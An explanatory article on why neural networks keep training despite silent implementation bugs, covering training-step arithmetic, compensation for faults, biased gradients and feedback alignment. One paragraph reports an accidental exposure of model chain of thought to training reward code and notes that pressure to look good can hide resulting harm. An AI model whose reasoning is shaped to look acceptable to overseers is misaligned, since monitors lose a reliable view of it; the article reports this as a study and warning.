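# Why neural networks train successfully despite implementation errors

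## The observation and the parts of a training run

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training code sets them by running the network on examples, measuring how far the output falls short (the loss), and changing each parameter slightly. It repeats these steps many thousands or millions of times. Like all code, training code contains implementation errors, or bugs, which are differences between what the code does and what its authors meant it to do. Some errors stop the program at once, while silent errors cause no crash or warning as training continues. A run with a silent error often succeeds by all the usual signs: the loss falls, training stays stable, and the outputs look plausible.

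Engineers noticed this before there was much training code. In the summer of 1951, Princeton graduate student Marvin Minsky and physics student Dean Edmonds built a learning machine now known as SNARC, which imitated a rat learning its way through a maze. Minsky, in *Building my randomly wired neural network machine* (2011), described it as a random network of simulated neurons, with little motors and potentiometers to change the strength of the connections. It had about forty neurons and nearly three hundred vacuum tubes, at a time when a radio with twenty tubes broke down often. Minsky told *The New Yorker* in 1981 that something in the machine was usually wrong. "I don't think we ever debugged our machine completely, but that didn't matter," he said (reprinted in Liu, 2024, *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*). He credited the random wiring, which made the failure of any single neuron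 nearly harmless. A fault in the design also let two or three simulated rats into the maze at once, and when one found a good path, the others tended to follow.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a similar surprise about ten years later with Madaline I. This network of simple units learned by noticing errors and making minor adjustments, according to Stanford Engineering's obituary of Widrow. The group finished the machine late on the night before a technical meeting and showed it sorting complex patterns the next day. They discovered afterwards that about a fourth of the circuitry was defective, with parts connected backward, short circuits and bad solder joints. Widrow's conclusion, which Liu quotes from a 1963 article, was more guarded than Minsky's: "The capacity of the system is diminished but it does not fail."

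A third example is MINOS II, which the research institute SRI built for the US Army in a project that ran from 1958 to 1967. Swaine's *Two Early Neural Net Implementations* (*Dr. Dobb's Journal*, 1989) describes a layer of 63 adjustable units feeding nine others, each of which took a majority vote among seven. After 28 passes through 50 aerial photographs, the machine could pick out the ones that contained tanks, and it then classified 32 of 34 new photographs correctly. William Huber, who monitored the project for the Army, wrote in 1967 that the machine's performance was hard to judge because it tended to "train around" its own defects. One day a power plug fell out of the wall and left MINOS II without one of its power supplies, and the only sign was that training took a couple more iterations than usual.

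Swaine takes the power plug story from Huber's paper, and all three stories are builders' anecdotes about wires. None of them gives the score of a machine without faults on the same task. The voting in MINOS II also makes the evidence slightly harder to interpret, since a committee of seven can give the right answer with three members wrong, even before anything has adapted. Still, Huber saw that when a machine adapts to its faults, the adaptation hides them from the people who test it, and this problem outlasted the hardware.

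### The same observation about code

Today the faults are mostly in software. Section 11.5 of *Deep Learning*, a standard textbook (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), explains why they are hard to detect. Most machine-learning models have several adaptive parts, so when one is broken, the others can adjust and the model can still reach roughly acceptable performance. For example, a wrong update rule for one group of parameters may not be apparent from the model's output.

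Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, wrote that a misconfigured network throws an error only if you are lucky: "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse." Betker (2023), in *Techniques for debugging neural networks*, called it infuriating that a deeply flawed network will often "work", in the sense that it classifies better than chance or generates samples that sometimes look right. When a new idea performs poorly, it is therefore hard for an engineer to tell whether the idea or the implementation is at fault. Good results can also mislead. In *Ablations are really important* (2023), Betker remarked that two people who each write a transformer (the network design behind current language models) from scratch will often end up with different performance. A technique that beats its rival in a paper may therefore only have been better implemented.

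The most recent version of the remark responds to a technical error that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The error had exposed part of its models' chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers, to the code that scored them in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* commented that lots of training issues can easily be "smoothed over by SGD". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, though the post uses the name loosely for every pressure in training to look good. Minsky took the smoothing as a reason not to worry about bugs, but Redwood Research takes it as a reason to worry more, since an issue that has become hard to notice may still harm the model's behaviour.

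Both attitudes can be right, about different bugs. To see which bugs, one has to know what happens in a training step.

### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next word. In an example small enough for the arithmetic to fit on a page, the training text contains the sentence "The kettle is on the stove." The data code splits this into an input, "The kettle is on the", and a label, "stove", which is the answer the model should give.

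The model uses its parameters to turn the input into a score for every word in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If word *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the words. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, *stove*, *table*, *roof* and *moon*, and all four scores start at zero. Each word then has a probability of 0.25.

Next the code computes the loss. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

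L = −ln p(label)

Here the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A model certain of the right word would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the right word shrinks toward zero. Karpathy recommends checking that a classifier with *n* possible answers starts with a loss of −ln(1/n), because a different value can indicate a mistake before training begins.

The next step is to compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. In the toy model, the four scores can serve as the parameters. The gradient entry for each score is the probability of its word, with 1 subtracted for the label, *stove*. This gives −0.75 for *stove* and +0.25 for each of the other words. A real network has many layers between its parameters and its scores, so backpropagation computes the gradient by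 applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer.

Finally the optimizer changes the parameters. In gradient descent it moves each one a small distance against its gradient:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 1, the score of *stove* rises to 0.75 and the others fall to −0.25. The probability of *stove* is now about 0.48, and the loss has dropped from 1.39 to 0.74. The code then repeats the cycle with new examples. It usually averages the gradient over a small random batch, which is why the method is called "stochastic" gradient descent. Many engineers use a variant called Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. Its steps therefore depend much less on the overall size of the gradient.

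The loss will not fall to zero, even with perfect code. Kettles also stand on tables, so the same input appears with different labels, and the best any model can do is assign each word a probability equal to its true frequency after that input. The loss floor is the lowest average loss any model could reach on the task as the code defines it.

A falling loss might also mean that the model has memorised its examples. Developers therefore also measure the loss on validation data, which are examples that the optimizer never uses.

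Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks that have no labels. The model produces an output, such as a whole answer or a move in a game, and a program, a person or another model scores it. The score is the reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. SNARC worked roughly this way, strengthening the choices that led its rat along a correct path. For language models, reinforcement learning usually follows a long period of training on next-word prediction.

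### The intended and the implemented objective

The objective is the quantity that training lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward). The intended objective is the one the developers meant to optimise, and the implemented objective is the one the code computes. An implementation error that makes the two differ is an objective error.

Suppose such an error in the toy model's data code pairs the kettle sentence with the label *roof*. The loss starts at 1.39, and the update raises the score of *roof* to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.74. These numbers are the same as in the correct run. The intended loss, the one for *stove*, rises from 1.39 to 1.74, but the program never computes it. Validation data that passed through the same faulty code would not reveal the error, because they would carry the same wrong label.

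Ordinary software seldom behaves like this. If a payroll program uses the wrong tax rate, the payslips are wrong, and the error can be calculated by hand. Some errors are less visible, but unit tests are a good defence against them because they run one piece of code and compare the result with a known answer. Training code is harder to check, partly because it doesn't produce the final output directly. It changes parameters, and each change depends on the earlier ones, including any errors in them. There is also no known answer to compare the result with. *Practical Methodology* gives the example of a network that reaches 5% error on a new classification task. There is no straightforward way to know whether correct code would have reached 3%, since the point of machine learning is to find behaviour that nobody could specify by hand.

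When there is no known answer to check results against, the chapter advises creating one, either by using a case so simple that the right behaviour is predictable or by testing one part in isolation. Karpathy suggests training on as few as two examples and confirming that the loss reaches its lowest possible value. This test is good at detecting a broken model or optimizer but weak at detecting an error in the objective, because a network can memorise two wrong labels as easily as two right ones. Karpathy therefore also advises looking at the data exactly as they enter the network.

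### Where an error can sit

The effect of a bug depends heavily on where it occurs in the training step. An error in the evaluation code, for instance, changes the number that the developers read but none of the model's parameters. *Practical Methodology* counts such errors among the most devastating because they can lead people to believe that a poor system works.

An error in the labels, the loss or the reward changes the objective that the code optimizes. In one of Karpathy's examples, a programmer means to clip the gradient, a common way of limiting the size of a step, but clips the loss instead. Above the limit the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so the examples on which the model does worst have no effect on training. In a 2018 account quoted by Liu, OpenAI researchers accidentally filled an array with zeros in their reinforcement learning code, which then counted game rewards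 as if an episode never ended. They caught the error only because the agent's forecast of future reward looked suspiciously periodic.

An error in the gradient or the optimizer leaves the objective unchanged but interferes with optimizing it. Whether anyone notices the error can depend on its size. *Practical Methodology* notes that in the idealised case of a quadratic loss, gradient descent increases the loss once the learning rate reaches twice its best value. A smaller excess only slows training. In Karpathy's experience, Adam is much less sensitive to a bad learning rate, so a wrong setting is less likely to be noticed.

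The order of the training examples also matters. In 2022, Liu took a Berkeley reinforcement learning course in which students had to train a simulated running animal to score above 300. A one-line bug in the starter code replayed past experience in the order it was recorded instead of at random. Liu's agent still learned, but its score fluctuated between about 250 and 300, and Liu passed by trying many random seeds and handing in the best runs. With the line corrected, the score climbed smoothly to 350, so the bug had lowered the achievable score by roughly 15 to 30 per cent.

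The remaining errors are inside the model or in the inputs it receives. The loss still measures the right thing, so training keeps pushing the parameters toward values that offset the fault. In Karpathy's best-known example, engineers forget to flip the labels when they mirror their training images, and the network may learn to compensate. But it can only do so if the inputs still contain the information it needs. *Practical Methodology* describes an early version of Google's Street View system for reading house numbers that cropped some photographs so tightly that digits were missing. No setting of the parameters could recover those digits, and the network gave the correct answers very low probability on those images. Developers found the fault when they sorted the images by the network's most confident mistakes, and a wider crop greatly improved the whole system.

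## How other parameters offset a fault in the model

Training can offset a fault inside the model if later layers are able to undo it. Suppose that one layer of a network produces a list of numbers h, and the next layer multiplies the list by a matrix of trainable weights W, giving Wh. A bug inserts a fixed transformation T between the two layers, so that the second layer receives Th instead. T might reverse the order of the numbers or multiply them all by ten. If T has an inverse, T⁻¹, then the weights WT⁻¹ cancel the fault exactly:

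(WT⁻¹)(Th) = Wh

The faulty network can therefore compute everything the correct one can, with different weights. The converse also holds, since weights V in the faulty network do the same as VT in the correct one. The lowest loss each can reach is therefore the same. Gradient descent lowers the loss of the code as written, including T, so it moves toward weights that cancel the bug even if nobody has noticed it.

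A transformation without an inverse merges distinct inputs. For example, a model might be trained to predict the last word of two equally common sentences, "The kettle is on the stove" and "The tile is on the roof". With correct code, the minimum loss is zero because the first noun determines the last word. If a bug swaps "kettle" and "tile" in every input, the minimum is still zero, and the model learns that *tile* goes with *stove*. But if the bug replaces both words with a blank, no model can do better than give each ending a probability of 0.5, and the minimum loss rises to −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Lost information is harmless only if it doesn't affect the answer or if another route through the network still carries it.

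Even when the lowest achievable loss stays the same, training may take much longer to reach it. Suppose T multiplies every number by 0.01. The next layer's weights then have to be 100 times larger, while their gradients are 100 times smaller. Under plain gradient descent, the layer's effect on the output therefore changes 10,000 times more slowly. Adam mostly removes the dependence on gradient size, so with Adam the change is only about 100 times slower. If T multiplies by ten instead, each step of plain gradient descent has 100 times its normal effect, and training may diverge.

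Offsetting a fault can also reduce the capacity left for the task. A matrix can absorb another matrix without extra parameters, but undoing a more complicated fault takes up parameters that could have served the task. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* explains that a network can learn to detect mirrored images and flip its predictions for them. Suppose the task is to tell whether a car in a street photograph points left or right. Mirroring turns a left-pointing car into a right-pointing one, but the label remains "left". Mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs, so a network that detects backward lettering can reverse its answer to match the label. Its answers are correct in use, where nobody mirrors the photographs. Plain drawings of arrows would offer no such clue, because a mirrored left arrow is identical to a right arrow. If the code mirrors half of the drawings,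 each drawing has either label equally often, and the loss floor is again 0.69.

Karpathy also describes code that rearranges an array wrongly and mixes data from different training examples. He writes that the network will typically still train acceptably because it learns to ignore data from the other examples. He gives no measurements for either bug.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, compare a faulty design with the intended one. Each of the 44 layers in their 20-billion-parameter language model runs an attention block, which combines information from different words, alongside a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. The team meant both blocks to share one layer normalization, which rescales their input and then applies a trainable scale and shift, but mistakenly gave each block its own. The two normalizations could learn identical values, so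 the faulty design can do everything the intended one can, and its lowest reachable loss cannot be higher. The team noticed the error too late to restart the run. In later small-scale experiments, it made no difference to performance.

### A bias update that ignores the gradient

So far T has been fixed. *Practical Methodology* gives an example of a fault that grows throughout training. A unit's bias is a trainable constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. Correct code changes it by the learning rate α times its gradient, but a programmer leaves the gradient out:

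b ← b − α

The bias now falls by α at every step, regardless of the data. According to the chapter, the weights may be able to compensate, depending on the input distribution. A single linear unit is enough to show how.

Let the unit have n inputs, all fixed at 1, so that its output is the sum of its weights plus b. Let e be the output minus the target, and let the loss be ½e². The gradient for each weight is then e. In one step each of the n weights changes by −αe and the bias changes by −α, so the new error is

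e − nαe − α

The error stops changing when nαe = −α, which gives

e = −1/n

As long as nα is below 2, the error settles at this value from any starting point. The output ends up 1 below its target with one input and 0.01 below with a hundred. The learning rate doesn't affect the final error. An error remains because the bias keeps falling, so the weights must keep changing to offset it, and they change only when there is an error.

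The weights meanwhile grow indefinitely, each by α/n per step. With a hundred inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, after 10,000 steps the bias has fallen by 100 and the weights have risen by about 1 each. The output is off by only 0.01, so someone who checked only the output would hardly suspect a bug. But if all the inputs fell from 1 to 0.99, the extra weight alone would lower the output by about 1, a hundred times the error seen in training.

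This compensation works because an input fixed at 1 acts as a bias. If the inputs average zero, the weights cannot offset the drift. For example, when each input is +1 or −1 at random, a larger weight raises the output on half of the examples and lowers it on the other half, so the average output doesn't change. After the same 10,000 steps, the average output is 100 too low and the loss is about 5,000.

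Most real inputs fall between these extremes. With a single input of mean 1 and variance 1, the weight ends up offsetting half of the drift, because a weight large enough to cancel all of it would amplify the input's variation too much. The run may also end before anyone notices a problem, since 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 lower the bias by only 1.

### Transposed experts in gpt-oss-20b

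A program can also introduce a fault into the parameters themselves when it loads an existing model for further training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026), a paper about Amazon's system for validating training code, describes such a case with gpt-oss-20b, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Every expert ends in a matrix called the down projection. While converting the model from its compressed format, the loading code transposed the down projections of all 32 experts, exchanging their rows and columns. The matrices are square, so transposing them did not change their shape, and no shape check caught the error.

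Training from this faulty load started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. A loss of 1.48 means a typical probability of about 23% for the right token (a word or piece of a word), while 17.08 means about one in 26 million. The model has a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens, so giving them all the same probability would give a loss of about 12.2. The faulty model's loss was higher than that because it assigned high probabilities to wrong tokens.

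The loss still fell, and the run passed Plumbline's convergence checks. Those checks test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end, but they do not evaluate the value of the loss. Plumbline also records a comparison with an earlier accepted run, but it did not yet use that comparison to pass or fail runs.

The falling loss showed that gradient descent could improve the model from where it started. The transposition happened once, during loading, so no faulty transformation stayed in the code, and the network could in principle have reached the same lowest loss as before. But it had lost whatever OpenAI's training had stored in the transposed matrices.

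But the fall in loss did not show that the model had recovered any of this. A model that starts at a loss of 17.08 can improve greatly just by becoming less confident or by learning which tokens are common, and neither requires working experts. Wen and colleagues do not report the final loss. Their convergence runs on each type of data last only 100 steps, a tiny fraction of the training that produced the original matrices.

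They found the error by reading the conversion code, then confirmed it by comparing the gradients from one training step with those from an independent implementation. The starting loss would also have revealed the error to anyone who knew what value to expect. For a loaded model, the expected value has to come from running the original model.

### Missing position encodings

Transformers offer a clean test for distinguishing a recoverable fault from lost information. Their attention blocks update each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. An average does not depend on order, so attention by itself cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers therefore add position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Forgetting to add them seems like a bug that should ruin a language model.

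Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, left out positional encodings on purpose. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters to predict the next token, once without encodings and once with each of three common kinds: a learned vector for every position, fixed vectors built from sine waves, and ALiBi, which lowers the attention between tokens in proportion to their distance. They then did the same with a masked language model, which fills in blanks in the middle of a text. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on validation data, so lower is better. The two columns are for different tasks and can't be compared with each other.

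| Position encoding | Next-token model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Without position encodings, the next-token model was almost as good as the one with learned encodings, while the masked model failed. The likely explanation is the causal mask, a rule in next-token models that stops each token from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself and the hundredth to a hundred tokens, so the number of available tokens reveals the position. Every token in a masked model attends to the whole text, so without encodings the network receives no information about order, and no setting of the parameters can recover it.

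Further tests support this account. Haviv and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict a token's position from its vector inside the model. The predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, became informative within four layers, and by the middle of the network were about as accurate as for a model with learned encodings. The model also used this information, since shuffling the earlier tokens raised the loss on the next one from about 4 to about 11.

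*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found position information in an untrained next-token model with random parameters and input vectors. This fits the statistical fact that an average of many random vectors varies less than an average of a few. Training may also create position information in other ways. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes it to similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens.

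The compensation is incomplete. In every comparison by Haviv and colleagues, the model without encodings had slightly worse perplexity, and its gap to ALiBi widened from 0.33 points on texts of 256 tokens to 0.81 on texts of 2,048.

Average perplexity can also hide large failures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested transformers on synthetic tasks designed to isolate particular skills, and those without position encodings scored close to zero. Adding Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its immediate predecessors, let them match models that use rotary encodings, a now common method that rotates vectors by an angle depending on position. They did slightly better than those models on a test of reasoning depth. Much ordinary text can apparently be predicted from the rough order of tokens, but these tasks require the exact positions of nearby tokens.

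Some designers now deliberately omit the encodings from part of the network. Meta's Llama 4 models of 2025, for example, have some attention layers without them. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) examines how layers that mix nearby tokens can supply the missing information to attention layers that span the whole text. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that a transformer without any encodings can carry out any computation if its attention window slides forward as it generates output. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

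### Frozen layers

If a programmer forgets to pass a layer's parameters to the optimizer, the layer keeps its random initial values throughout training, and the surrounding layers have to adapt to its output. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) gives an idea of how well trained parameters can compensate for untrained ones, because its experiment froze almost the entire network.

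The researchers used image classifiers with batch normalization, which standardises each feature (a pattern that a layer computes from the image), multiplies it by a trainable scale and adds a trainable shift. They trained only these scales and shifts and left all other parameters at their random initial values. In a 110-layer network, the scales and shifts made up about 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters, or 0.48%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this network classified 69.5% of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and the same network with all its parameters trained reached 93.3%.

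Much of this success came from choosing among random features. Training pushed between a quarter and a half of the scales close to zero, which switched off the corresponding features. Larger networks have more features to choose from, and accuracy rose from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. The choice of trainable parameters also mattered. When Frankle and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly chosen weights instead, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 56%.

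The remaining parameters could do less on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network with only its scales and shifts trained had the right answer among its top five guesses for 32% of the images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Training the output layer as well raised the best result to 57%.

Freezing 99.5% of the network still left a working classifier, and an engineer is unlikely to introduce a fault that large by accident. The classifier's accuracy might look like a reasonable first attempt on a new dataset. It was 24 points lower than the fully trained network's on CIFAR-10, but an engineer would need both results to notice the loss.

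### Blobs in generated faces

A network's compensation for a fault is sometimes visible in its output. StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company Nvidia, produced convincing faces, but most of its images contained a small blob that looked like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), the developers traced the blobs to a design flaw. The code did what they intended, so this was not an implementation error, but a network compensates for both kinds of fault in the same way.

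The generator represents an image as a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record the strength of one feature at every point. A normalization step rescaled each map separately to a standard mean and spread, erasing any information carried by their relative strengths. Karras and colleagues proposed that the generator had learned to work around this step by placing an intense spike at one spot in a map. The spike dominates the map's statistics, so its height determines how much the normalization shrinks the rest of the map.

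For example, a map of 64 by 64 points, half of them +1 and half −1, has a standard deviation of 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. Doubling every value would have no effect, because normalization would halve them again. But if the generator sets a single point to 640, the standard deviation rises to about 10, and normalization shrinks the other 4,095 values to about ±0.1. The generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by adjusting one spike, although the spike produces a blob.

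The blobs disappeared when the developers removed the normalization, which supports their hypothesis. They had to explain why the blobs persisted through training, since StyleGAN trains against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones and should have detected them. The benefit of controlling signal strength presumably outweighed the penalty. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the blobs to an escalation of signal strength that the architecture encourages. It notes that neither of the two techniques StyleGAN combines produces the blobs by itself.

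The standard quality score, the Fréchet inception distance, did not reveal the problem. It compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Karras and colleagues measured 4.40 for the original design and 4.39 after a redesigned normalization eliminated the blobs. People found the flaw by looking at the pictures, and because the blob was present in the internal feature maps of nearly every image, even when it was hard to see in the picture itself. The blob was missing in perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were severely corrupted because the trained generator had come to depend on it.

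### When correcting the bug damages the model

A model that has adapted to a fault depends on it, so correcting the fault introduces a new error. Once the weights have become WT⁻¹, for example, deleting T from the code changes the layer's output from Wh to WT⁻¹h. Similarly, a model that learned from the swapped sentences will put the kettle on the roof when it receives the right noun. The same thing happens if the fault was in the training code but not in the program that runs the finished model.

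OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, has such a dependence. Its learned position encodings are stored in a table with one row per position, and the first token uses row 2 rather than row 0, the natural choice. A comment in Hugging Face's *modeling_opt.py*, a program for running the model, calls this offset a "hack" that other models lack. The offset matches a convention in an older Facebook library, where *Source code for fairseq.modules.positional_embedding* shifts the row numbers to make room for padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. The offset is therefore more an inherited quirk than a mistake, but it affects the model as an indexing bug would.

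The offset's only effect on training is to add two rows to the table. No row has a meaning at the start, so row 2 can serve for the first token as well as row 0. But someone who sees the finished model without knowing its history may well take the offset for an error. On Hugging Face's forum, TimeRobber asked in *OPT has max_embedding_size 2050* whether to correct the model's stated limit of 2,048 positions, since the table had 2,050 rows, and then worked out that the offset explained the difference.

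If a programmer tried to fix the code by removing the offset, the first two tokens would receive rows that had never represented a position in a text. The third token would receive the row trained for the first, and so on. This could still make the model worse, even though the distances between most tokens would stay the same. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) took trained models, including OPT, and moved whole sentences to later positions without changing anything else. On a test of grammatical judgement, every model except RoBERTa became much worse. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their best perplexity at the original position.

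Results on six other tasks also mostly fell with OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, though erratically, and some prompts worked better after a shift. Larger models were more sensitive. These experiments used shifts such as 100, 200 or 300 positions, so they do not measure the damage from a shift of two, which could be much smaller. However, the shifts moved sentences only to rows that already represented positions in a text, while removing OPT's offset would also bring in two rows that did not.

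Further training can let a model adapt to the corrected code, but the model may need a lot of it. When Sinha and colleagues briefly trained the models on shifted sentences and tested them at the same shift, the results were still worse than without any shift.

Correcting the code and the parameters together is safer. For OPT, a programmer could delete the offset and move every row of the table up by two places, and the model would compute exactly what it did before. In general, this means multiplying T into the weights that follow it. Where that is impractical, the code has to keep the bug. Anyone who runs GPT-NeoX-20B needs code with two separate normalizations per layer, because nothing in training kept their values equal.

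Faults in the update rule affect how the parameters change, not how the model uses them, so correcting the faulty bias update after 10,000 steps does not immediately change the model's output. The bias stops falling, and a few more steps of training remove the leftover error of 0.01.

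## Wrong gradients that still lower the loss

With most of the faults described so far, backpropagation still computed the correct gradient of the loss for the network as coded. A bug can also corrupt the gradient, so that the optimizer no longer moves the parameters in the direction of steepest descent. Training often works anyway, because a small enough step in any downhill direction lowers the loss.

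To make this precise, let f(x) be the loss at parameters x and let g be its gradient there. If the slope of the loss changes only gradually, which is roughly true of real networks, then moving from x to y obeys the descent inequality:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + g·(y − x) + (K/2)‖y − x‖²

The term g·(y − x) is the change in loss that the slope at x predicts. The last term limits how wrong this prediction can be, and K is larger when the slope can change faster. Suppose a faulty optimizer takes a step of length s at an angle θ to the correct direction, −g. The inequality becomes

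f(y) ≤ f(x) − s‖g‖cos θ + (K/2)s²

If θ is less than 90 degrees, cos θ is positive and the middle term lowers the loss in proportion to s. The last term grows with s², so it is the smaller of the two when the step is short. The loss is certain to fall for any s below 2‖g‖cos θ/K. The best guarantee comes from half that length, and it is a reduction of at least

‖g‖²cos²θ / 2K

With a correct gradient, cos θ is 1. An error of 60 degrees in the gradient's direction leaves a quarter of the guaranteed progress, and an error of 80 degrees leaves about 3%. Beyond 90 degrees, a short step raises the loss, so a programmer who gets the sign of the whole gradient wrong will soon notice.

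These fractions assume that the step gets shorter as the error grows. If the step length stays at ‖g‖/K, the best value for a correct gradient, the guarantee disappears at 60 degrees. Engineers usually respond to an unstable run by lowering the learning rate, which can make a run with a wrong gradient work without revealing why it was unstable.

However, the computed gradient can't be completely wrong. In a network with a million parameters, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine typically about 0.001 in size. A step in that direction makes only a millionth of the progress of a true gradient step, even when it goes downhill.

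### When the error stops progress

The inequality covers a single step. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analysed whole runs in which every gradient contains a systematic error b as well as random noise. They assumed that the error satisfies

‖b‖² ≤ m‖g‖² + ζ²

Here m limits the part of the error that shrinks with the gradient, and ζ limits the part that doesn't. If ζ is zero and m is below 1, training with a suitable learning rate still approaches a point where the true gradient is zero, as it would with correct gradients. Training needs up to 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or up to 1/(1 − m)² times as many if random noise is the main obstacle.

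Some engineers introduce such errors deliberately. Sending gradients between machines takes time, so a training system may send only the largest entries and treat the others as zero. Keeping the largest 1% gives an m of at most 0.99, so without noise the run needs at most about 100 times as many steps, and it may need far fewer.

If ζ is above zero, training can stop making progress once the true gradient is about as small as the persistent error. The squared length of the gradient then stays near ζ²/(1 − m), and training longer or lowering the learning rate does not remove this remainder. The bias update that ignored the gradient had this kind of error, so its output never quite reached the target.

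A persistent error can also make training diverge. In an example by Ajalloeian and Stich, the loss has a slope of 1 everywhere to the right of x = 1, and the code subtracts 2 from every slope. The computed slope is −1, so a run that starts in that region moves further right at every step.

These results are for SGD. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) proves similar ones for optimizers that adapt their step sizes, including RMSProp, a close relative of Adam.

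### Random numbers in the backward pass

*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) deliberately replaced part of backpropagation with random numbers and found that the network still learned, although one would expect a bug that did this to make the updates useless.

In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, a matrix W₀ turns the input x into hidden activities h = W₀x, and a second matrix W turns h into the output. The error e is the target minus the output. To update W₀, backpropagation multiplies e by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, to find how each hidden unit affected the error. The brain probably can't do this, because the neurons that carry the error backward would need access to the strength of every forward connection. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore replaced Wᵀ with B, a matrix of random numbers that stayed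 fixed during training, and left the update for W unchanged.

The hidden layer now receives Be as its learning signal instead of Wᵀe. These two signals are within 90 degrees of each other if

eᵀWBe > 0

At first the angle averages about 90 degrees, so the updates to the hidden layer don't help. But the angle soon shrinks, and since B is fixed, this must be due to changes in W.

Two steps of arithmetic show why. Suppose both matrices start at zero and the network trains on one example, whose input has length 1. In the first step the hidden activities are zero, so W doesn't change, while W₀ becomes αBexᵀ. The output is still zero in the second step, so the error is still e, but the hidden activities are now αBe. The correct update for W multiplies the error by these activities, which gives

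W = α²eeᵀBᵀ

Substituting this into the condition gives eᵀWBe = α²‖e‖²‖Be‖², which is positive unless Be is zero. W has come to resemble Bᵀ because it learned from activities that B had shaped. Lillicrap and colleagues called the method feedback alignment.

They tested feedback alignment on three tasks. In the first, a linear network had to imitate a linear function, and the loss fell as quickly with random feedback as with backpropagation. The loss hardly fell when they trained only W, so the hidden layer must have been learning something useful. In the second, a network with 1,000 hidden units had to recognise handwritten digits. Feedback alignment had an average test error of 2.1% over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When they randomly deleted half of the entries in both W and B, the error was still only 2.4%. In the third, the network had to imitate a nonlinear function.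 Adding a second hidden layer improved the results of both methods, so the error signal remained useful after passing through two random matrices.

Feedback alignment resembles the compensation in the previous section, since correctly trained weights adapt to a fixed fault. But its updates to the hidden layer do not follow the gradient of any loss, as Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021) note in *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*.

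Song and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can reach zero training error under random feedback without any alignment. The weights barely move from their starting values, and the output layer, which has the correct gradient, can fit the data almost by itself. Alignment appeared only when they added a penalty on large output weights.

In *How and When Random Feedback Works*, Garg and Vempala (2021) studied linear networks with one hidden layer. They proved that feedback alignment finds the best solution if the hidden layer is wide enough to represent the target exactly, but can end far from the best solution if the layer is narrower. They also showed that feedback alignment and gradient descent can reach nearly the same error with almost unrelated hidden representations. A normal loss is therefore weak evidence that the hidden layers learned what they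 would have with correct gradients.

### Where random feedback fails

Feedback alignment works much less well in deep networks. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Backpropagation reached 71.9% accuracy and feedback alignment 1.4%, barely better than guessing. In their smaller networks, the upper layers aligned with the random feedback but the lower ones did not. The updates were also confined to a few directions, which seems to have stopped further alignment.

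Batch normalization and the Muon optimizer together raised the accuracy of feedback alignment to 46.1%. Both spread the updates over more directions, Muon by giving the different directions of a matrix update equal strength. Backpropagation with the same two changes reached 75.2%.

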